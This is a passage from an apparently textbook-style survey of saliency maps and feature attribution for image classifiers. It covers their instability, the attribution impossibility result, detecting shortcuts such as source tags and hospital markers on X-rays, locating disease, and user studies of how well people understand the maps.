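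Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it requires equal scores only for networks whose explained outputs are equal, and here the logits differ. The solution is to explain a quantity that the shift does not change. In a difference between two logits, g cancels, so a map of S_a − S_b depends only on the relative probability the network assigns to the two classes. The shift also leaves probabilities and log-probabilities unchanged. In practice, though, the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, and a logit difference requires the user to name a rival class.

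Ordinary training does not fix g either, so this also matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients still look meaningful in standard networks. They observe that one can treat exp(S_c) as an unnormalised probability density over images of class c, so the logits contain an implicit model of what each class looks like. They hypothesise that training happens to bring this model close to the distribution of real images.

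Srinivas and Fleuret tested the hypothesis by training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that strengthens this match. The gradients became more structured and explanatory, and weakening the match had the opposite effect. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map partly shows what the network treats as typical of a husky, including features that huskies share with every other dog. Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend measuring the effect of pixel deletion by the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit is ambiguous in the same way.

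### Small changes to the image

Maps can also change when the network stays the same and the image barely changes. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) has a gradient of (1, 1) at (0.49, 0.49) and (0, 0) at (0.51, 0.51), although its output rises only from 0.98 to 1. Integrated Gradients changes less, giving each input a score of 0.49 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. Researchers have also found imperceptible changes to photographs that alter a map substantially without changing the predicted class.

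Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace the instability to curvature. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function, the gradient is H′(w·x)w, and moving from x to x′ changes it by at most

max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Low curvature and small weights guarantee a steady gradient map. For Integrated Gradients, the bound also depends on the slope of H and the distance to the baseline. A ReLU bends abruptly, so this bound gives no guarantee for inputs on opposite sides of the bend.

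SmoothGrad reduces this instability, but it explains a smoothed version of the network. Adversarial training changes the network instead. It searches for the small alteration to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps sparser and less sensitive to noise in the image, but worsened a second measure of stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. They partly reversed this decline by adding a block that blurs the activations of an early layer.

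The table gives accuracy and this second measure for gradient maps. Lower instability is better, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy, instability | CIFAR-10: accuracy, instability | ImageNette: accuracy, instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9%, 11.03 | 90.9%, 2.33 | 96.3%, 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 79.9%, 13.12 | 80.5%, 2.55 | 70.8%, 2.88 |
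| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3%, 11.77 | 80.8%, 2.54 | 66.6%, 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10 the blurring recovered almost nothing. The loss of accuracy is large, and the steadier maps explain a different network from the one ordinary training would have produced. In one study, 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, which is a measure of plausibility. The average rating rose from 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training to 3.33 for adversarial training with blurring.

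An unstable map can still be faithful. If the network's gradient changes sharply between two nearly identical images, a correct gradient map must change sharply too. But the instability prevents generalising from one image to the next, so a user who wants to do that should compute maps for several slightly altered copies of the image and check which regions stay bright.

### When methods disagree

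Different methods often give very different maps of the same decision, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) called the disagreement problem. Some of these disagreements are harmless. At x = 1, the gradient of 0.8x² − x is +0.6 and its Integrated Gradients score is −1.51, and both are correct because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what to report with an attribution, so that the assumptions behind each method are visible. Without such a report, someone could try several methods and publish only the map that supports the conclusion they prefer.

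Agreement between methods can be just as uninformative. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the axioms of Integrated Gradients tend to produce similar attributions. With a single feature, as in the quadratic example, all complete methods with the same baseline must agree exactly. They would all return −1.51, even though the output rises with x. Agreement is better evidence when the methods could have disagreed, for instance when a gradient map and an occlusion map both highlight the snow behind a husky.

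### Equally good networks with opposite rankings

Retraining a network can also change which features it relies on most. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved that no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step.

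The theorem concerns global importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value over a dataset. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has a higher importance score in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties, which is unrelated to the completeness property of saliency maps.

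The proof has one premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It states that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. A ranking without ties must place one of the two features above the other. A stable ranking gives the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

This premise does not require the two models to be equally good, but the result would matter little if the worse model could be discarded. Caraker and colleagues therefore add a symmetry argument. If exchanging two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping those inputs in any model that favours one of them produces a model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. Each ranking then occurs half the time, provided that training is random and treats the features alike,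 and that exact ties have zero probability. They argue the condition on ties only informally.

Strongly correlated features are nearly interchangeable, though real features are rarely exactly so. In a linear model, the extra loss from moving weight from one feature to another is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.98, moving the weight adds one fiftieth as much loss as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

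Caraker and colleagues retrained small neural networks on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features and used Shapley estimates to compare the features' importance. For 87% of the 435 pairs of features, the less common order of importance appeared more than 10% of the time. Repeating the estimate for a single fixed network produced this much variation in only 11% of pairs, so most of the instability came from retraining. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 40% of cases across networks but never for the fixed network. Some of the variation may come from using different test examples in each run. For boosted decision trees, keeping the test set the same reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

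The order of two correlated features by importance becomes unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never became unstable.

The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models and accept ties between features that the averages can't separate. The averages describe what models of that kind tend to use rather than what the deployed model uses. The method can also require many models. In the boosted trees, perimeter and area still changed order 30% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. The rate fell to zero at 50, but there were only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same.

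Someone who wants to explain one fixed network can avoid the theorem by giving up stability. That network's ranking is reproducible and can be faithful. But if it puts perimeter above area, that doesn't show that perimeter matters more for diagnosing cancer, since an equally accurate network might rank them the other way round.

A saliency map is local, meaning that it scores the features of a single input. Caraker and colleagues argue that local scores are, on average, at least as unstable as scores averaged over a dataset, because averaging reduces variation. Their argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features' scores unchanged. In a single image the gap may be much larger, for instance if a bird's beak is visible and its wing is not. However, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so their exact order probably depends on the training run even if the same region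 stays bright.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is separate from this result. It concerns one model at a time and does not require correlated features. Caraker and colleagues say it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but that is incorrect, since Integrated Gradients has both properties.

### Do proxies and retrieved cases share these problems?

A proxy can give the wrong direction for the same reason as a complete attribution. A straight line fitted to 0.8x² − x evenly over the range from −0.8 to 1 has a slope of −0.84, although the function rises at x = 1. Its R² of 0.84 over that range looks respectable, but the line predicts −0.63 at x = 1, where the true output is −0.2, so a fidelity check close to the input would reveal the problem. A line fitted between 0.9 and 1.1 has the correct slope, +0.6. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, so the theorem of Bilodeau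 and colleagues applies directly to its scores.

The softmax shift affects a proxy only if the proxy imitates the logits. A decision tree that predicts the network's chosen class, or a LIME formula for a probability, stays the same. Collinearity is harder to avoid, because a tree that needs one of two nearly identical features can split on either, and retraining the network may change which one it uses.

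Günther and colleagues extend their analysis to rules and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and no debts", that defines a region where most inputs get the same class. Anchors and Shapley values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but they are if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

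The inferences a counterfactual supports also depend on how the program finds it. If an altered input is provably the closest one with a different class, then every closer input has the original class. Most programs return only some nearby input with a different class, which guarantees nothing about other inputs. It still shows that the network classifies that one altered input differently, which may be all a loan applicant needs to know.

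Twin systems that retrieve cases by contribution cannot distinguish between inputs with equal contributions. For 0.8x² − x, the inputs 0.25 and 1 have the same output and therefore the same contribution, −1.51, so a twin would treat them as identical. Yet the slope at 0.25 is −0.6, so a small increase in x lowers the output there, while it raises the output at 1. The retrieved case supports the current output but does not show how that output would change.

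The softmax shift can also change which case a twin retrieves. In the earlier COLE example, the query had activations (2, 1, 5) and the predicted class had weights (3, 2, 0). The search by contributions returned case A, with activations (2, 1, 0), instead of case B, with (0, 1, 5). Adding 3 to the third feature's weight for every class leaves all the probabilities the same, but the contributions become (6, 2, 15) for the query, (6, 2, 0) for A and (0, 2, 15) for B. The distance to A is now 15 and the distance to B is 6, so the twin retrieves B. Using contributions to a difference between two logits would prevent this, as it does for maps. A search by activations returns B both before and after the shift.

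Collinear features may cause less trouble for retrieval than for ranking. If two features are almost equal in every case, weighting either one gives nearly the same distances, so two networks that rank them in opposite orders could still retrieve the same neighbours. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues does not cover retrieval, so checking whether the neighbours stay the same would require retraining the network and repeating the search.

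## Uses: finding shortcuts and locating disease in scans

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a photographer's label that appears mostly on pictures of horses. A network that relies on a shortcut can do well in testing but fail on images from elsewhere, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. Researchers also call this reliance the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Finding shortcuts is one of the main uses of saliency maps, and an easy one, because the map often only has to show that the network's evidence lies in an irrelevant part of the image.

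### A source tag on photographs of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a deep network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of an image's local patterns. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of everyday things, and both recognised horses well. In maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the deep network's evidence lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

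The deep network had a different shortcut. It accepts only square images, so software had padded the borders of non-square ones, and the padding on pictures of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by eye.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one way to measure the similarity of two maps h_i and h_j:

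s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the maps diverge. A clustering algorithm then groups similar maps. For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs fell into four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to judge whether each group reflects a sensible way to recognise a horse.

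### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861.

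Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia network, to name the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One heatmap for this network is brightest on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The map shows that the token reveals the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The token was not necessary for identifying the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the map were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

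Better evidence came from changing the training data. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital system showed pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those systems and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The network had evidently learned to use the hospital as a clue, though the experiment does not show which image features revealed the hospital.

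DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used saliency maps to decide which experiments to run. Like several published studies, they trained networks on 408 COVID-19 X-rays gathered from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks could use any consistent difference between the two collections as a shortcut. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image.

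DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect, so pasting in a foreign patch does not explain the whole change. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight heart-monitor wiring, tubes and annotations, and describes these only as possible shortcuts. That caution is right, because a bright region only suggests what the network uses. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about spurious features is another reason to test that suggestion on the network.

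### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A source tag is easy to recognise as a shortcut once a saliency map highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help people who do not know what to look for. They planted three signals in training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee arthritis and naming dog breeds.

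To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the planted class. A "normal" network reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever signal was added. The researchers then used SSIM to compare each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. The table gives the similarity for images containing the tag. The first number in each pair is for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal network.

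| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when it is present, but often almost as clearly for a network that does not rely on it. On dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that relied on it. Some of these false alarms may be partly correct, since a normal network could respond slightly to the tag without changing its answer. All four methods had difficulty with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

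Someone who does not suspect a tag may inspect only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on clean images. For bone age, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. However, they also class scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, as a rule of thumb, so most of the maps did differ between the networks. That difference would still be little use to someone with no normal network for comparison. A simpler reason the maps fail here is that the images contain no tag to highlight.

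They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a list of influential training images and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-defined concept. The table gives median ratings, first for the normal network and then for the network with a shortcut.

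| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| TCAV | 4, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Influential training images | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the network with the shortcut, and only when warned. Even then, someone has to think of tags before TCAV can test for them. The maps still helped somewhat. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network one point below the normal one, while unwarned people who saw no explanation rated the two equally.

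*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different types of explanation on a common scale. Even if an explanation method scored well, its users would still have to choose which images to explain.

### Searching a whole dataset

Delzer and Bender point out that a few sensible heatmaps cannot rule out a shortcut, because many images do not contain it. If a cue appears in 2% of images, someone who inspects 50 random maps has a 36% chance of never seeing it. SpRAy reduces this risk by processing every map, but it did not work well in their tests, where the rarest combinations of class and cue had only eight training images each. It performed poorly when the cues were complex or the groups very unequal in size.

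Other methods summarise saliency maps by region. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and tabulates the saliency scores by segment across the dataset. The method can therefore find shortcuts that change position between images, and it detected some that appeared in only a small fraction of images. However, it depends on the segmentation to separate the shortcut from its surroundings.

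In medical scans, the cue a network uses as a shortcut may be invisible to people. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, though clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shortcuts by comparing the audited network with one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex and another trained to predict sex. For each network, the paper's method, OSCAR, ranks the regions of every scan by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor.

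Two networks might also rank regions similarly because both need the same part of the body. A partial correlation allows for this by removing what each ranking shares with the ranking of the balanced network. If r_TS is the correlation between the audited network (T) and the sex predictor (S), and B is the balanced network, the standard formula is

(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

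If r_TS is 0.7, r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.58, so most of the resemblance remains after the adjustment.

On chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, the correlations were stable across training runs and changed with the strength of the shortcut in the training data. Weakening the suspect regions at test time also reduced the disadvantage of the worst-served group. Achara and colleagues describe the correlations themselves as correlational evidence. Two networks could also use different features in the same region.

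OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute, but it doesn't need the shortcut regions to be marked. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also needs a label for the attribute. It groups maps to separate several shortcuts, then alters the identified regions to see whether the network's performance changes. Both methods can test whether a network relies on sex, but they don't solve the problem in the 2022 study, where nobody knows which attribute to test.

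### Finding shortcuts with examples and proxies

Training images can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the image being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of training images of sheep but not of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal. Bacha and George ranked the training images by how closely each image's loss gradient, with respect to the network's parameters, aligned with the misclassified image's gradient. The most influential images showed sheep with the red square, and saliency maps on those images marked the square.

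That is an advantage over a map of the misclassified image alone, but a Grad-CAM map of a training image with the square might have revealed it too. The ranking helped by showing which training images to examine. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, influential training images alone did not help people tell the two networks apart.

Counterfactual images don't require such a search. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The model altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. Because many features changed at once, the researchers still needed the marker swap to measure the effect of the markers alone.

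Counterfactuals can also help repair a network. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program alters an image until the network changes its answer, and a person or a reliable model decides whether the true class has changed. If making a watermark bolder was enough to change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the altered image goes back into the training data labelled "not smiling". Delzer and Bender found this the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared, though Bender had helped develop it.

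A local linear proxy such as LIME cannot show that a shortcut is absent either. A proxy built on background information could find more diffuse cues. For example, one could predict the pneumonia network's output from the hospital alone and measure the fit. But a good fit would not prove that the network used a shortcut, because a perfect detector would also give higher scores at a hospital with more pneumonia. One would have to compare patients with the same diagnosis.

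### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, people also use saliency maps to locate disease. In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark that compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists on chest X-rays. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that they evaluated seven methods on several network architectures. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

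One of the benchmark's measures was intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. If an outline covers 100 pixels, the highlighted region covers 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. This measure can give coarse maps low scores even when they highlight the right place. If a map divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Highlighting only the cell that contains a 100-pixel nodule would score less than 0.1, although no other cell would score higher.

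The same review describes a study by Arun and colleagues, who tested eight saliency methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest). They concluded that the use of saliency maps in medical imaging needs additional scrutiny.

### Two reasons to miss a lesion

A saliency map that scores badly against a radiologist's outline may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network did not use the lesion. The second could happen with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors treat with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues note that these tubes often appear in the NIH X-rays labelled positive, so a network might learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. A faithful map would then score badly because it highlighted the tube. If the map highlighted the lung instead, it would score well but hide a dangerous fault, since the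 network could miss pneumothorax in emergency patients who do not yet have tubes, when detecting it matters most.

Comparing maps with outlines cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but replacing the lesion with healthy-looking tissue and running the network again can help.

| The map marks | Output after removing the lesion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion | Falls | The network used the lesion and the map located it |
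| The lesion | Stays the same | The map is wrong, or other evidence is enough |
| Something else | Falls | The map missed evidence that the network used |
| Something else | Stays the same | The network probably used something else, or has redundant evidence |

In the last case, removing the tube as well would show whether the network depended on it. Whatever fills the gap has to look natural, because the choice of fill can change the result, as the breast MRI study showed.

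Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. An unsure network may often have failed to find the lesion, and part of the gap would then be due to the network rather than Grad-CAM. But this is only a correlation, and large, obvious lesions could both raise the network's confidence and be easier to outline.

Neither a proxy model nor retrieved cases can replace a saliency map for locating disease. A proxy such as LIME can highlight part of a scan, but its segments may not follow the edge of a lesion. A similar past scan with a confirmed diagnosis may support the network's answer without showing where the disease is in the new patient. Retrieved cases could help expose a shortcut, for instance if every retrieved pneumothorax had a chest tube.

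### Heatmaps in clinical products

American device regulations put software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans in a different category from software that directs their attention to suspicious areas. The first category, triage software, excludes marking or highlighting a specific location in the original image. Makers of the second kind have to show that it improves clinicians' performance, but a product could do so by outlining lesions accurately while basing its own diagnosis on something other than those lesions.

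DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, partly because testing at other hospitals can miss shortcuts that exist everywhere. For example, a network could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women, and their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections of X-rays. This is a strong argument for auditing a model before release with maps, altered images and comparisons between groups. It gives less support for displaying a heatmap beside every scan, because a clinician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands.

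### Locating objects without marked outlines

In weakly supervised localisation, a network learns only from class labels, and a program turns its saliency map into a box or an outline. This is useful because labelling an image "bird" takes far less work than tracing the bird. The outlines can also serve as training data for a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class. When Selvaraju and colleagues did this on PASCAL VOC 2012, replacing class activation maps with Grad-CAM maps raised the intersection over union from 44.6% to 49.6%.

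A saliency map used to outline an object needs to cover the whole object, whether or not it explains the network's decision. If a network recognises birds by their heads, a faithful map marks only the head. For a bird of 1,000 pixels with a head of 200, even a perfect map of the head would have an intersection over union of only 0.2 with the whole bird. In 2017 Yunchao Wei and colleagues addressed this by repeatedly erasing the highlighted region and training a network on the altered images, so that it had to find other parts. They then merged the regions from each round. The merged region covers more of the object, but it no longer shows the evidence that any one network used.

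There are also other ways to get an outline. In 2020, Junsuk Choe and colleagues showed that researchers had been tuning supposedly weakly supervised methods on images with marked locations. When they gave every method the same small set of these images, newer methods offered no major improvement over class activation mapping. Training a localisation model directly on the marked images worked better than any of them. If someone can trace even a few objects per class, the tracings may therefore be more useful than a better saliency map.

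## What people learn from maps, proxies and examples

Researchers who test explanations on people measure at least four things. Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or feel that it helps them. Trust is how willing they say they are to rely on the system. Prediction is whether they can tell what the network will do with a new input. Decision quality is whether they make better choices with the network's help. Researchers can check predictions and decisions against correct answers, but satisfaction and trust are opinions.

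People's satisfaction with an explanation, their trust in the network, their ability to predict its mistakes and their ability to decide when to ignore it may not improve together. For example, one classifier called any animal in front of snow a wolf. A map that marks the snow may lower people's trust in the network, but it helps them predict the next mistake and decide when to ignore the answer. A crisp map centred on the animal's face could please them and raise their trust while leaving them worse at both tasks. If they then accept wrong answers, they are over-relying on the network.

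### Satisfaction and trust

Bhusal and colleagues also asked the 65 graduate students who rated gradient maps whether each map made them trust the classification. The average trust rating rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary training to 3.14 for adversarial training with blurring, but the networks trained the second way were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets. The students did not know which network had produced which map, so they were responding to how the maps looked. When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with blurring as the most comprehensible. None of the questions had a correct answer, so we can't tell whether the students learned anything from the cleaner maps.

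Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, gave 60 people from outside AI research a task with a correct answer. Participants saw five images on which three networks made the same predictions, along with each network's saliency maps, and had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. They did this twice, before and after either reading about the maps for 15 minutes or asking one of two chatbots about them. The chatbots were LLaVA-1.5, a general vision-language model, and EMCEE, a version of it that the researchers had trained to discuss explanations.

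People who studied LIME maps by reading chose correctly 36% of the time before reading and 32% after. They rated their understanding at 4.6 before and 4.4 after on a 7-point scale, above the midpoint, although their choices were no better than guessing. EMCEE improved both choices and ratings more than LLaVA-1.5 or reading did, but each combination of group and mapping method had only about five people.

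Zhang and colleagues also selected images on which the more accurate networks had more reasonable maps, so people could answer correctly by choosing the most sensible-looking map. The same strategy would have failed on the networks of Bhusal and colleagues, because people preferred the maps from the less accurate ones. The test therefore shows that people learned to read the maps as the researchers intended, but not that they could audit an unfamiliar network.

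### Predicting a classifier from its maps

A better test of understanding is to take the explanations away and ask people to predict the network's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test on three tasks in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. During training, one group saw only the images and answers, while others also saw saliency maps. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map might reveal the answer without helping participants understand the network. Of the 1,150 people who took part, 723 passed the researchers' screening.

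Colin and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

In the first task, a biased network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The network misclassified half of the images, so naming the animal did not help people predict its answers. People who trained without maps predicted its answers correctly 61.6% of the time on average, and those who trained with Grad-CAM did so 82.5% of the time, so Grad-CAM's utility is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot distinguish by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a 50-layer ResNet often confused.

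A control group saw "bottom-up" saliency maps, the older kind, which mark whatever is conspicuous in a scene and do not depend on the network.

| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up saliency (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
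| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps on huskies and wolves. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better on leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

The control maps lowered performance on two of the three tasks, but this is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The maps slightly raised performance on the leaves, and the differences between all the groups on the foxes were small enough to be chance. The control group is more useful for ruling out another explanation of the gains, that any coloured overlay makes people pay closer attention.

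To explain the failure on foxes, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the maps helped. This fits the argument that a map shows which region matters but not what in that region matters. Both kinds of fox have ears in the same place, and a highlighted ear does not show which ear shape the network associates with which fox. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis that builds on this work, Fel (2024) concludes that maps can reveal biases in simple settings but not in complex ones, and turns to methods that extract concepts.

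With only three tasks, other interpretations of the results remain possible. The biased network's mistakes followed one simple rule about the background, but its mistakes on foxes may have followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 images, whatever explanation came with them.

### Users and metrics disagree

If a metric could identify the maps that help people, researchers could skip most user studies. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps, estimated how often a 50-layer ResNet classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

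| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Which map was best depended on the type of measure. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, including deletion.

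People were also more confident than their results justified. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. They then made wrong predictions for 37% to 40% of the images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study had no comparison group without maps, so it is unclear how much of that small advantage came from the maps. Grad-CAM's lead may also be partly due to presentation, because its heatmap lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and guided backpropagation had none behind it.

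Kares and colleagues tentatively suggest guided backpropagation for audits, where faithfulness matters most. Their metrics support this, but an auditor also needs maps that change with the class being explained, and guided backpropagation maps may barely change.

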